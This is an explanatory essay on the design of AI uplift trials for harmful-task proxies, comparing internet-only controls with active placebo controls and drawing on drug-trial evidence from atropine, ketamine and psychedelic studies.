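# Active placebo controls in trials of whether AI helps people attempt harmful tasks

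## Uplift trials, control arms and placebos

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures uplift, the change in people's performance on a task when they have access to an AI system. In safety research, the tasks stand in for harmful ones. For example, volunteers with no laboratory training might try to grow human cells or assemble a piece of DNA, which takes skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous virus. Some volunteers can use an AI assistant and the internet, others can use only the internet, and researchers compare how far each group gets. Companies and governments increasingly use the results when deciding how to release and regulate AI systems.

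One weakness of this comparison is that everyone knows whether they have the AI, and people who expect it to help may work differently from people who feel left out. An assistant also helps with ordinary tasks, such as drawing up a schedule, that have little to do with dangerous knowledge. Drug researchers faced a similar problem when patients could tell a real drug from a sugar pill by its side effects. One response was the active placebo, which copies the drug's noticeable side effects but lacks its intended effect. In an uplift trial, the active placebo might be an assistant without the hazardous capability, meaning the knowledge or skill whose effect on harmful tasks the researchers want to measure.

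### Random assignment and the control arm

If volunteers chose whether to use the AI, those who used it would probably be keener on technology and better at using it, and their results would reflect those traits as well as the AI's effect. Random assignment prevents this by giving each group, or arm, the same mix of skill, patience and experience on average. A difference between arms that is larger than chance would produce must then come from something that happened after the assignment.

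Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized trials that compared an AI arm with a control arm, and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues call the word "uplift" a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not improve performance, so measured uplift can be zero or negative.

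The trials' tasks vary as much as their sizes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months, and 47 people with a science background and some knowledge of Python worked on longer coding tasks.

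Uplift is the AI arm's performance minus the control arm's, so its size depends on what the control arm has. Suppose 30 percent of people with an AI assistant finish a task, against 20 percent of people with the internet and 5 percent of people with nothing. The assistant's uplift is 10 points compared with the internet and 25 points compared with nothing. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's Copilot, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete. Some studies give the control arm a human expert or other software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this type, recommends that researchers justify their choice among no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool and standard practice. Studies of misuse commonly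 use an internet-only arm, with search engines and websites but no AI assistant.

### Blinding, role by role

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used reporting standard for medical trials, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin, who exposed mesmerism, an eighteenth-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. Researchers often describe a trial as "double blind", but the phrase has no settled meaning. A survey of researchers from 200 trials that carried the label found 18 different combinations of people who had not known the assignments. It is clearer to consider each role separately.

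Participants who know which arm they are in may try harder, lose interest, look for help elsewhere or drop out. Staff who know the assignments may treat the arms differently. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who is enthusiastic about AI and introduces the study more fully to the AI arm. Assessors, who decide whether a participant has succeeded, may mark one arm more generously, especially when marking takes judgment, as with a written plan. Analysts can favor a result by choosing which time points to report or which participants to leave out.

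Uplift trials can usually blind everyone except the participants. Researchers can strip names and other identifying details from written work, shuffle it, and hand it to graders who have no other part in the study, although a grader may still recognize prose that an AI wrote. Analysts can write their code before they learn the assignments. Hong and colleagues kept the assignments from investigators, analysts and all staff but two coordinators, who collected the laboratory samples, and they mixed the samples from both arms before anyone assessed them. Their participants, however, could tell which arm they were in, because the network either let them use a chatbot or blocked it. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that the conversation with the AI is explicit and central to the task, and that there is often no way to disguise it. Some medical trials cannot blind participants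 either, such as one mentioned in *CONSORT 2025* that compared the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb.

How much a lack of blinding biases results is uncertain even in medicine. *CONSORT 2025* cites several studies in which trials without blinding exaggerated the benefits of treatment, and several others that found no such pattern. Blinding assessors matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain, and hardly at all for death. Many uplift outcomes are relatively objective, since a machine can count living cells. But an automatic count prevents only assessor bias. If a participant gets discouraged and stops trying, the count will still be low, even though it is accurate.

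### How people react to their arm

An expectancy effect is a change in behavior or results that comes from what people believe a treatment will do. Participants in the AI arm who believe the assistant is an expert may attempt steps that would otherwise look impossible, and persist for longer. They may also guess that the researchers expect the AI arm to do better, and try harder to please them. Both effects would raise measured uplift above what the assistant's answers contributed. Belief could also lower measured uplift if people trusted the assistant so much that they stopped checking its answers.

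People in the control arm know that others have the AI, and this may change how hard they try. In compensatory rivalry, they work harder to show that they can do as well without it, which raises the control arm's results and shrinks measured uplift. In resentful demoralization, they feel shortchanged and stop trying, which inflates measured uplift. In the example above, 30 percent of the AI arm and 20 percent of the internet-only arm finished the task, an uplift of 10 points. With the same AI, the researchers would report an uplift of 5 points if rivalry raised the internet-only arm to 25 percent, or 15 points if demoralization lowered it to 15 percent.

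*In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) traces both terms to the methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. The paper describes rivalry more narrowly, as control participants getting the treatment for themselves outside the trial. In an uplift trial, that would mean secretly using a chatbot, which would also shrink the measured difference.

Random assignment does not prevent these reactions, because they begin only once people learn their arm. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* gives the example of a trial comparing a drug with psychotherapy, in which 80 of the 100 participants would prefer the drug. Randomization puts about 40 of those 80 in each arm, so the arms are balanced on preference, but 80 percent of the drug arm are pleased with their assignment and 80 percent of the therapy arm are disappointed. In a study of AI,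 just as large a share of volunteers may well prefer the AI arm.

Some medical researchers plan for rivalry and demoralization. The protocol in *Action Plan to enhance self-management and early detection of exacerbations*, for a trial in patients with a chronic lung disease, lists both as risks, along with the chance that patients who received the new program would give more favorable answers out of loyalty to its staff. There is less evidence about these reactions in uplift trials. The two arms in Hong and colleagues' trial reported similar effort and frustration throughout, but this is only weak evidence against a large reaction in either direction, because people were rating themselves and rivalry in some could have offset demoralization in others.

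### Inert and active placebos

Drug trials deal with these reactions by giving the control arm something that participants could mistake for the treatment. For imipramine, an older antidepressant, an inert placebo is a lactose pill that looks the same and has no noticeable effect on the body. An active placebo would be a substance such as atropine, which researchers have used in antidepressant trials because it dries the mouth, as imipramine does, but does not treat depression.

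Sugar is inert in most trials, but it is a real treatment for low blood sugar, as water is for dehydration. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1986), in *The placebo concept in medicine and psychiatry*, therefore defined placebos relative to a particular disorder and to a theory of how the treatment works. The theory identifies the treatment's characteristic features, which supposedly bring about the improvement, and everything else about the treatment is incidental. Holman (2015), in *Why Most Sugar Pills Are Not Placebos*, illustrates the division with fluoxetine, which Eli Lilly has sold as both Prozac and Sarafem. The chemical is the characteristic feature and is identical in both. The pill's color and price are incidental, although Sarafem costs roughly 15 times as much. On Grünbaum's account, a treatment is a placebo for a disorder if none of its characteristic features helps with that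 disorder, so most sugar pills are placebos.

Holman argues that they should not, at least when they are meant to serve as controls. He imagines a society that believes in healing with sandstone. Its healers run a trial in which a device holds either sandstone or amethyst against each patient's skin, hiding the stone from both patient and healer. Both groups improve, but the sandstone group improves more because sandstone scratches the skin. Patients with scratches conclude that they are getting the real treatment, and that belief makes them better. The amethyst satisfies Grünbaum's definition, yet the healers wrongly conclude that sandstone itself heals.

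Holman counts a control as a placebo only if it meets three conditions in the trial at hand. It must share the treatment's incidental features, so that it raises the same expectations. None of those features may relieve the disorder on its own. And the control must cause the same side effects as the treatment, or at least leave patients with the same beliefs about which treatment they are getting. A lactose pill can match a drug's shape and color, but it usually doesn't match the side effects, and this difference changes what patients believe they are taking.

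Holman's evidence comes from a US National Institute of Mental Health trial that compared imipramine with a lactose pill. Of the 27 patients on imipramine who gave a guess, 26 believed they were taking the drug, while about half of those on lactose guessed correctly. Side effects predicted the guesses, but improvement was not a statistically significant predictor. When Holman added patients' beliefs to the regression, the estimated benefit of imipramine on the symptom measure fell from 0.32 to 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The regression covered only a few dozen patients, so the analysis may have missed that some guessed "drug" because they felt better. The result is strong evidence that the lactose pill failed as a placebo, but much weaker evidence that imipramine has no effect.

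### Sorting the features of an AI assistant

Another of Holman's examples is closer to the problem in AI. In a trial of knee surgery for osteoarthritis, surgeons gave one group of patients only incisions, washed out the joint in a second group, and both washed out the joint and removed damaged tissue in a third. They acted out the missing steps, even splashing saline so that patients would hear it. The right placebo group depends on which treatment heals. It is the group that had only the washing if removing tissue heals, and the group that had only incisions if washing does.

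The features of an AI assistant also range from incidental to characteristic. The chat window, quick replies and confident tone are incidental on almost any theory of how the assistant helps with a laboratory task. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends matching the window by giving the control arm the same layout with the AI features disabled. Like a lactose pill, this control looks like the treatment, but anyone who uses it will know within a minute that the AI is missing. The hazardous capability is characteristic by definition, because the trial is meant to measure its effect.

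General assistance lies between the two. It is the help any competent assistant gives, such as planning, summarizing and explaining ordinary concepts. In a trial of whether people do better with AI than without it, general assistance is part of the treatment, and an internet-only arm is the natural control. To measure what the hazardous capability adds, researchers should hold general assistance constant by giving it to the control arm too.

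The analogy with side effects weakens here, because a dry mouth does not relieve depression, whereas a good plan does help a novice finish an experiment. Holman counts as characteristic any feature that improves results independently of belief, whatever the researchers call it. By that standard, an assistant that plans well but lacks the hazardous capability is not a placebo for AI assistance as a whole. It can still be the correct control for that capability, just as washing out the knee is the correct control for removing tissue, even though the washing may itself be a treatment. Researchers would also have to decide where general assistance stops. Explaining why cell cultures must stay sterile is textbook biology, but recognizing contamination in a novice's photograph could count as either ordinary help or the skill under test.

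## What active placebos have shown in drug trials

Drug researchers have run trials with active placebos since at least the early 1960s, so there is some evidence about when the method works and when it fails. Much of the evidence comes from psychiatry, where many drugs have noticeable side effects and trials measure success largely by how patients say they feel.

### From a dry mouth to a better score

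Patients in a drug trial know they may get either the drug or a placebo, and they usually know the drug's common side effects. A patient whose mouth goes dry after a few pills can infer that the pills contain the drug. That gives the patient hope, and a hopeful patient may sleep better, pay more attention to good days and report less sadness. A patient who notices no side effects may infer the opposite and feel let down. A doctor who hears about the dry mouth can also infer that the patient is taking the drug, and rate the patient's progress more generously.

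Suppose an antidepressant improves scores on a depression scale by 2 points, hope improves them by 3 points, and disappointment worsens them by 1 point. Patients on the drug improve by 5 points and patients on a lactose pill get worse by 1, so the trial shows a benefit of 6 points, three times the drug's real effect. If the placebo dries the mouth as the drug does, both groups have the same reason to hope. The drug group still improves by 5 points, but the placebo group now improves by 3, so the trial shows the drug's real effect of 2 points. This assumes that hope adds as much to a working drug as it does to a placebo, which may not be true.

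*Active placebos versus antidepressants for depression* (Moncrieff, Wessely and Hardy, 2009) cites a trial with problem drinkers in which beliefs about who was taking the drug predicted the outcome ratings, although there was no evidence that the drug worked. Those beliefs therefore probably didn't come from a real drug effect. But some people may have cut down on drinking for other reasons and then concluded that they were on the drug, so the trial does not prove that belief improved anyone's results.

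### Atropine and the older antidepressants

Imipramine and other tricyclic antidepressants dry the mouth because they block acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that helps control saliva. Atropine also blocks acetylcholine, so when the placebo contains a small dose of atropine, no one can tell from a dry mouth which pill a patient is taking.

Moncrieff and her co-authors combined nine trials, published between 1961 and 1984, that compared a tricyclic antidepressant with an atropine placebo in a total of 751 people with depression. The trials used different scales, so the reviewers expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The antidepressants beat the placebo by 0.39 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.54), but the effect fell to 0.17 (0.00 to 0.34) without one outlying trial. The average patient on an antidepressant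 did better than 65 percent of the patients on the placebo by the higher estimate, and better than 57 percent by the lower one, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

The outlier was a 1961 trial by Daneman, with an effect of 1.1 standard deviations. Only 9 percent of its placebo patients had improved after eight weeks, which is unusually few, and many patients had dropped out. The reviewers also suspected that the raters knew which treatment each patient was getting and that Daneman had reported outcomes selectively. They decided to exclude the trial only after seeing its result, which can bias a review, but the trial's flaws are good reasons to trust the lower estimate more.

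Most of the earlier reviews that Moncrieff and colleagues cite, which did not select trials for their active placebos, put the effect of antidepressants between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. The lower atropine estimate is well below that range, and the higher one is roughly at the bottom of it. Even the lower estimate is weak evidence that atropine removed an expectancy effect, because the two sets of trials also differed in their patients, scales and length. Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that unblinding may inflate results in trials with inert placebos, but they called this tentative because the trials were few and old, and adding or dropping a single one changed the result.

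Blinding with atropine was also imperfect. In two of the nine trials, researchers asked the assessors to guess who was on the drug, and the guesses were slightly better than chance, though not significantly so. In one of these, by Weintraub and Aronson, both assessors gave better ratings to the patients they believed were taking imipramine. Although they rated nearly the same patients, the hospital director's ratings implied an effect of 0.14 standard deviations and the ward doctor's implied 0.63. In a third trial, side effects were more prominent on the real drugs than on atropine. The estimate of 0.17 may therefore still include some expectancy effect.

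### Testing both placebos in one trial

A fairer comparison uses both kinds of placebo in one trial and assigns patients to them at random. Call the average improvement D on the drug, A on the active placebo and I on the inert one. The drug's measured benefit is D − I against the inert placebo and D − A against the active one. These benefits differ by A − I, which doesn't depend on D, so a trial can measure the difference without giving anyone the drug. If the active placebo does not itself treat the illness and patients still improve more on it than on the inert one, then trials with inert placebos exaggerate the drug's benefit by A − I.

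Laursen and colleagues looked for every trial of this kind published up to October 2020. Their 2023 review, which Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* summarizes, includes 21 trials with 1,462 participants, in fields such as pain and psychiatry. (Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, including the one on atropine.) The main analysis used the 14 trials in which participants reported their own symptoms at the first assessment after treatment. Participants did better on the active placebo by 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse.

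That interval is too wide to settle the question. Suppose a drug beats an inert placebo by 0.3 standard deviations. None of that benefit comes from the choice of placebo if the true gap between the placebos is zero, but two-thirds of it does if the gap is 0.20. Laursen and colleagues also repeated the analysis in seven other ways, and two of these gave larger, statistically significant gaps. One of the two covered the five trials with a low risk of bias, where the active placebo was better by 0.24, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.34. These five were not typical clinical trials, so their result may not apply to ordinary patients, even though more careful trials would normally deserve more weight.

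The active placebos had noticeable effects, since the odds of a reported harm were about three times as high on them as on the inert placebos. A small average gap could have several causes. Expectation may matter little for the symptoms in these trials, or the side effects may not have persuaded people that they were on a real drug. Unpleasant side effects could also have canceled out some of the benefit of expecting to improve. The reviewers scored how well each active placebo copied its drug and how likely it was to treat the illness. Neither score explained the differences between trials, but with so few trials, the reviewers could easily have missed a real relationship.

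### Side effects of the placebo itself

An active placebo is a real drug, so it can change the outcome directly. If atropine relieves depression, as some unblinded studies have suggested, a trial that uses it as a placebo will underestimate the antidepressant's effect. Moncrieff and colleagues cite a randomized trial that found no difference in mood between people given an atropine-like drug that acts in the brain and people given one that acts only in the rest of the body. That counts against an antidepressant effect in the brain, but the question came up again when researchers tested scopolamine, a close relative of atropine, as an antidepressant. *The Potential of Scopolamine as an Antidepressant in Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the randomized trials, calls scopolamine's effect unclear and possibly absent. Atropine has raised similar doubts outside psychiatry. *Placebo and Side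 Effects Confound Clinical Trials on New Antitussives*, a review of cough medicine trials, describes a study of the painkiller diclofenac whose researchers concluded that their atropine placebo might relieve pain.

An active placebo can also make a drug look better than it is, because a placebo that makes patients drowsy or nauseated may worsen their scores. The review of cough-medicine trials also raises the ethical objection that an active placebo exposes people to unnecessary side effects and possible harm. Moncrieff and colleagues thought that a new active-placebo trial of antidepressants would be difficult to run because many clinicians would consider it unethical. Some side effects are also very hard to copy. Certain new cough medicines alter the sense of taste in a distinctive way, and it is difficult to think of a harmless substance that would do the same.

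These difficulties help explain why active placebos are rare. Laursen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 percent of randomized drug trials use a placebo, but they found only 21 trials that had compared an active placebo with an ordinary one. Researchers also seldom check whether an ordinary placebo has kept patients blind. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* cites analyses in which only 5 to 7 percent of antidepressant trials had tested their blinding.

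An active placebo can sometimes reproduce a drug's side effect without its therapeutic effect. Scopolamine dries the mouth by acting on the body and, if it relieves depression, presumably does so by acting on the brain. The protocol in *A randomised, double-blind, active placebo-controlled, parallel groups, dose-response study of scopolamine hydrobromide* therefore uses glycopyrronium as the placebo, because it has similar effects on the body but cannot pass from the blood into the brain. Glycopyrronium should dry the mouth without relieving depression, although patients might still notice that it lacks scopolamine's mental effects, such as drowsiness.

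### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anesthetic that can quickly relieve depression at lower doses. During the infusion, many patients dissociate, meaning they feel detached from their body or surroundings. Saline, the usual inert placebo, doesn't cause this, so some researchers have used midazolam, a sedative, as an active placebo. Jelovac, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression*, cite a meta-analysis in which ketamine's benefit was 1.8 standard deviations in trials with saline and 0.7 in trials with midazolam. A large expectancy effect in the saline trials would explain the gap, but so might other differences between the two sets of trials.

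Their own trial, at a hospital in Dublin, compared ketamine with midazolam in 62 inpatients, who received up to eight infusions alongside their usual care. At the end of treatment, the ketamine group scored 3.2 points better on a 60-point depression scale. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the 7 to 9 points that researchers regard as the smallest important benefit. However, the trial enrolled only 65 of a planned 104 patients, and its confidence interval, which ran from 8.5 points in ketamine's favor to 2.2 points in midazolam's, does not rule out a useful benefit.

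Midazolam kept some patients from guessing which drug they had received. After the first infusion, 78 percent of the ketamine patients guessed correctly, compared with 46 percent of the midazolam patients. By the end of treatment, the midazolam figure had risen to 60 percent. The blinded assessors who scored the patients' depression were much more accurate, correctly identifying 91 percent of the ketamine patients and 87 percent of the midazolam patients after a single infusion. The two drugs feel and look different, since midazolam made patients visibly sleepy while ketamine caused more dissociation and elevated mood. Six ketamine patients but no midazolam patients reported nausea.

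Jelovac and colleagues suggest that expectation may have inflated even the small difference they found. Patients' ratings of their own symptoms support this, because they were almost equal in the two groups. The 3-point difference appeared only in the scores of assessors who had mostly worked out which group each patient was in. In a trial this small, though, chance could produce the same pattern.

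In a 2023 trial that Jelovac and colleagues mention, researchers gave the infusion while patients were under general anesthesia for surgery, so that neither group would have the experience that an active placebo is meant to imitate. The blinding worked, and a single dose of ketamine had no significant effect on depression. Expectation may have produced much of the benefit in earlier trials, but ketamine might also work partly through the conscious experience, or the anesthetics might interfere with the drug.

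Other surgical trials have had different results. *The role of ketamine and its enantiomer in managing depression and pain* describes one in which 303 breast cancer patients with mild to moderate depression received saline, ketamine or the closely related drug esketamine at the start of anesthesia. Both drug groups had lower depression scores than the saline group for up to a month. Ketamine also relieves pain, which could lift a patient's mood after surgery without treating depression directly. Trials under anesthesia therefore don't show that ketamine's benefit comes entirely from expectation, but they show that researchers can sometimes blind patients by hiding a drug's effects instead of copying them.

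### Psychedelics

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, are even harder to disguise. Researchers have tried niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing and tingling, as an active placebo. *Psychedelic-Assisted Therapies for Psychosocial Symptoms in Cancer* notes that niacin copies some of the bodily sensations but none of the altered perception or mystical feelings. *Therapeutic Use of LSD in Psychiatry* reports that in an LSD trial that used the stimulant ephedrine instead, therapists correctly guessed the drug in 19 of 20 cases.

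Another option is a low dose of the psychedelic itself. The same review describes an LSD trial in which 20 micrograms was too weak to keep patients or therapists from recognizing the control group. Yet in *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants who had taken 20 micrograms guessed in 87 percent of sessions that they had received some LSD. Participants therefore have to mistake the control dose for the full dose, not just notice its effects. Raising the control dose makes this more likely, but it also makes the control more likely to treat the illness.

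One psilocybin trial partly succeeded in hiding which dose patients received by also keeping the design from its staff. *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety* compared a high dose with a very low one in patients with life-threatening cancer. Five of the eight staff members who answered a questionnaire about the design had misunderstood it, and four of them thought there might be three or more doses. The staff who sat with patients guessed the size of each dose on a 10-point scale, averaging 7.0 for the high dose and 1.7 for the low dose. They rated more than 13 percent of the high-dose sessions at 4 or below and more than 12 percent of the low-dose sessions at 4 or above, but in most sessions they could tell the doses apart.

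These failures are typical. *Psychedelics ‘promising but not prime time,’ say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) describes a University of Toronto review of 112 randomized trials of psychedelics and related drugs, only 33 of which had checked their blinding. Blinding failed for more than 90 percent of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and the psychedelic drink ayahuasca, and for up to 85 percent in placebo-controlled trials of MDMA.

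A more convincing placebo might not solve the problem. *Psilocybin for Depression* raises the possibility that the mystical state itself produces the benefit. If so, a placebo that reproduced that state would also treat depression. General assistance creates a similar difficulty in uplift trials.

Some researchers have given up on blinding and instead compare groups of patients who all know what they are taking. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) compares psychedelic trials with trials in which patients knew they were taking an ordinary antidepressant. It found no statistically significant difference in depression, according to *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, but the comparison is indirect, and the trials differed in their patients and in the intensity of treatment. Even when both groups know what they are taking,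 someone who has volunteered for psilocybin may expect far more from it than another patient expects from a familiar pill.

### What regulators accept

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected MDMA combined with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, partly because participants could tell what they had taken. The agency published final guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. Two months later, senior officials wrote that the agency was open to trials that replace the inert placebo with another active drug or a lower dose of the same drug, as Mezher (2026) reports in *FDA to consider ‘innovative approaches’ to psychedelic drug development*. They added that the agency may still expect a trial with an inert placebo, because it shows which adverse events the drug causes. An active placebo's own side effects would obscure this.

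Companies sometimes choose a low dose for reasons other than imitating the drug. An executive at Cybin, which is developing a drug related to psilocybin, said in Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA finalises psychedelic clinical trial guidance* that the low dose in its late-stage trial should have little or no noticeable effect on patients' thinking. Patients will probably recognize such a dose as easily as an inert placebo.

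The FDA will soon have to decide how much weak blinding matters. Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*, reports that Compass Pathways completed its application in November 2026 for psilocybin as a treatment for depression that other treatments have not relieved. Nearly 600 people took part in the second of its two large trials. Pinching (2026), in *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*, describes a benefit that lasted six months. A large trial reduces the role of chance but does not remove a bias that affects every participant who recognizes the drug. Butler, Jelen and Rucker (2022), in *Expectancy in placebo-controlled trials of psychedelics*, accept that such trials probably overestimate the benefit significantly. They argue that regulators should not automatically reject a drug for this, since many other treatments are also hard to blind.

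### When an active placebo has worked

No active placebo has met every requirement, but atropine probably came closest. It worked as well as it did because the dry mouth that antidepressants cause is a simple sensation that another drug can produce, and because dry mouth isn't what relieves depression. Psilocybin's effects, however, are too complex to copy, and they may be part of the treatment.

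An active placebo must also have no effect on the illness. Researchers can check for one by adding a third group that takes an inert placebo, as some of the trials in Laursen and colleagues' review did. But if patients do better on the active placebo than on the inert one, the cause could be either a real treatment effect or their belief that they are taking the drug. It helps to know beforehand how the active placebo works, as with glycopyrronium, which cannot reach the brain.

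Participants are easier to blind if they don't know how the real drug feels. Hovmand (2023), in *Risk of bias in randomized clinical trials on psychedelic medicine*, therefore recommends active placebos in people who have never taken psychedelics. Blinding may also be easier when participants have fewer chances to learn, since midazolam was more convincing after one infusion than at the end of treatment. Assessors also need to be blinded. In the Dublin trial, an assessor who had not seen or heard about the infusions might have found it harder to guess which drug a patient had received.

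Researchers can find out whether an active placebo has worked only by asking people to guess their group, preferably early on. Later, patients who have recovered may guess "drug" because they feel better. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* recommends also asking people the reason for their guess. If they guessed from side effects, the placebo was a poor match, but a guess based on improvement is a sign that the treatment may work.

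## The case for comparing AI users with people who have only the internet

Drug researchers use an active placebo to find out whether the drug itself relieves an illness. A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to answer a broader question about how much more people could do with it. Many researchers therefore compare people who have only the internet with people who also have the full assistant, which is the AI system under test with its hazardous capability available. The difference between the two arms' results is the total effect, which combines the effects of the hazardous capability, general assistance, and whatever people gain or lose by expecting the AI to help.

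The argument for counting all of these effects is that they would also occur in a real attack. An attacker would know that the model was an AI, would probably have read about what it can do, and would use it to plan the week as well as to solve technical problems. A novice who would normally give up at a difficult step might keep going because the AI's confident tone suggests that the next attempt will work. If it does work, the harm is as great as if the AI had supplied a rare piece of knowledge, so an estimate that left out this persistence would make the release look safer than it is. An attacker would also make mistakes by trusting the AI too much, so the estimate should include those as well.

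Common definitions of uplift fit this view. Paskov and colleagues describe uplift studies as measuring performance relative to a status quo. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about one of the company's 2026 models, defines significant uplift to a malicious actor as "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Both definitions compare having the model with not having it, no matter which of its features makes the difference.

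### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

Medical researchers would call this a pragmatic approach. The term comes from *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, by the statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967). They thought most trials were badly designed because researchers had not decided which of two problems they were solving. An explanatory trial tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, while a pragmatic trial helps doctors choose between treatments, whatever makes one better than the other.

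*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, a history of the distinction, recounts their main example. Doctors want to compare radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy that follows 30 days of a drug meant to make the cancer more sensitive to it. In an explanatory trial, the patients who get radiotherapy alone would also wait until day 31, so the drug would be the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, they would start radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would normally make a patient wait a month for no reason. The result would combine the drug's benefit with any harm from the delay, but future patients given the drug would experience both too.

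Belief works like the delay in this example. Researchers running an explanatory trial use a placebo to remove differences in belief, while those running a pragmatic trial leave belief in as part of the treatment. The same history applies this distinction to mesmerism. Franz Mesmer proposed an unblinded trial comparing his patients with those of ordinary doctors. It might well have shown that his patients felt better, but it could not have shown that his "animal magnetism" existed. The royal commission ran its blinded tests to find out whether it did.

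In a pragmatic trial, researchers keep counting patients who stop taking a drug, because patients do that in ordinary life too. Schwartz and Lellouch thought explanatory trials should exclude these patients, because they were unsuitable for testing the mechanism. Most researchers now count everyone in both kinds of trial, because excluding people can make the groups unequal again.

By these standards, an internet-only arm is a pragmatic control and a control assistant would be an explanatory one. The pragmatic estimate includes people in the AI arm who write poor prompts, ignore the assistant or quit halfway through.

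### Novices in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest public one of its kind when it appeared in February 2026. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm.

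The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two side tasks covered handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction or protocols. The staff gave them only a goal for each task and an inventory of materials, some irrelevant, and let them try as often as they liked. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol.

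Participants in the internet-only arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and every AI tool they knew of, including the summaries at the top of search results. The AI arm had the same websites plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which arm they were in, so the course can't explain a difference between the arms, though it may have shown the internet-only participants what AI could have done for them.

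Four people in the AI arm (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. One more success in the AI arm would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the AI arm's rate to the internet-only arm's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

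The trial had low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

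Results for individual tasks were more informative. In the AI arm, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet-only arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also reached this goal about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 versus 62.5 percent, and statistically significant. But the pragmatic estimate includes everybody, and selecting people by attendance can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

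Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. However, the AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

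For a decision about release, the top of that interval may matter more than the middle. It suggests mid-2025 AI models probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at such tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

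Participants may also have used the AI badly. Forty percent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph to the AI, heavier users were no more likely to grow cells successfully, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On the pragmatic view, the estimate should include poor use because real novices would use the AI poorly too. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that such an estimate measures how well people do with AI now. Someone deciding whether to release a model may instead need to know how well people will do after a few years of practice.

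A trial reveals little about whether AI helps if the task is so hard that few people succeed, or so easy that most succeed without AI. The task was too easy in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Tests then found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the internet-only group.

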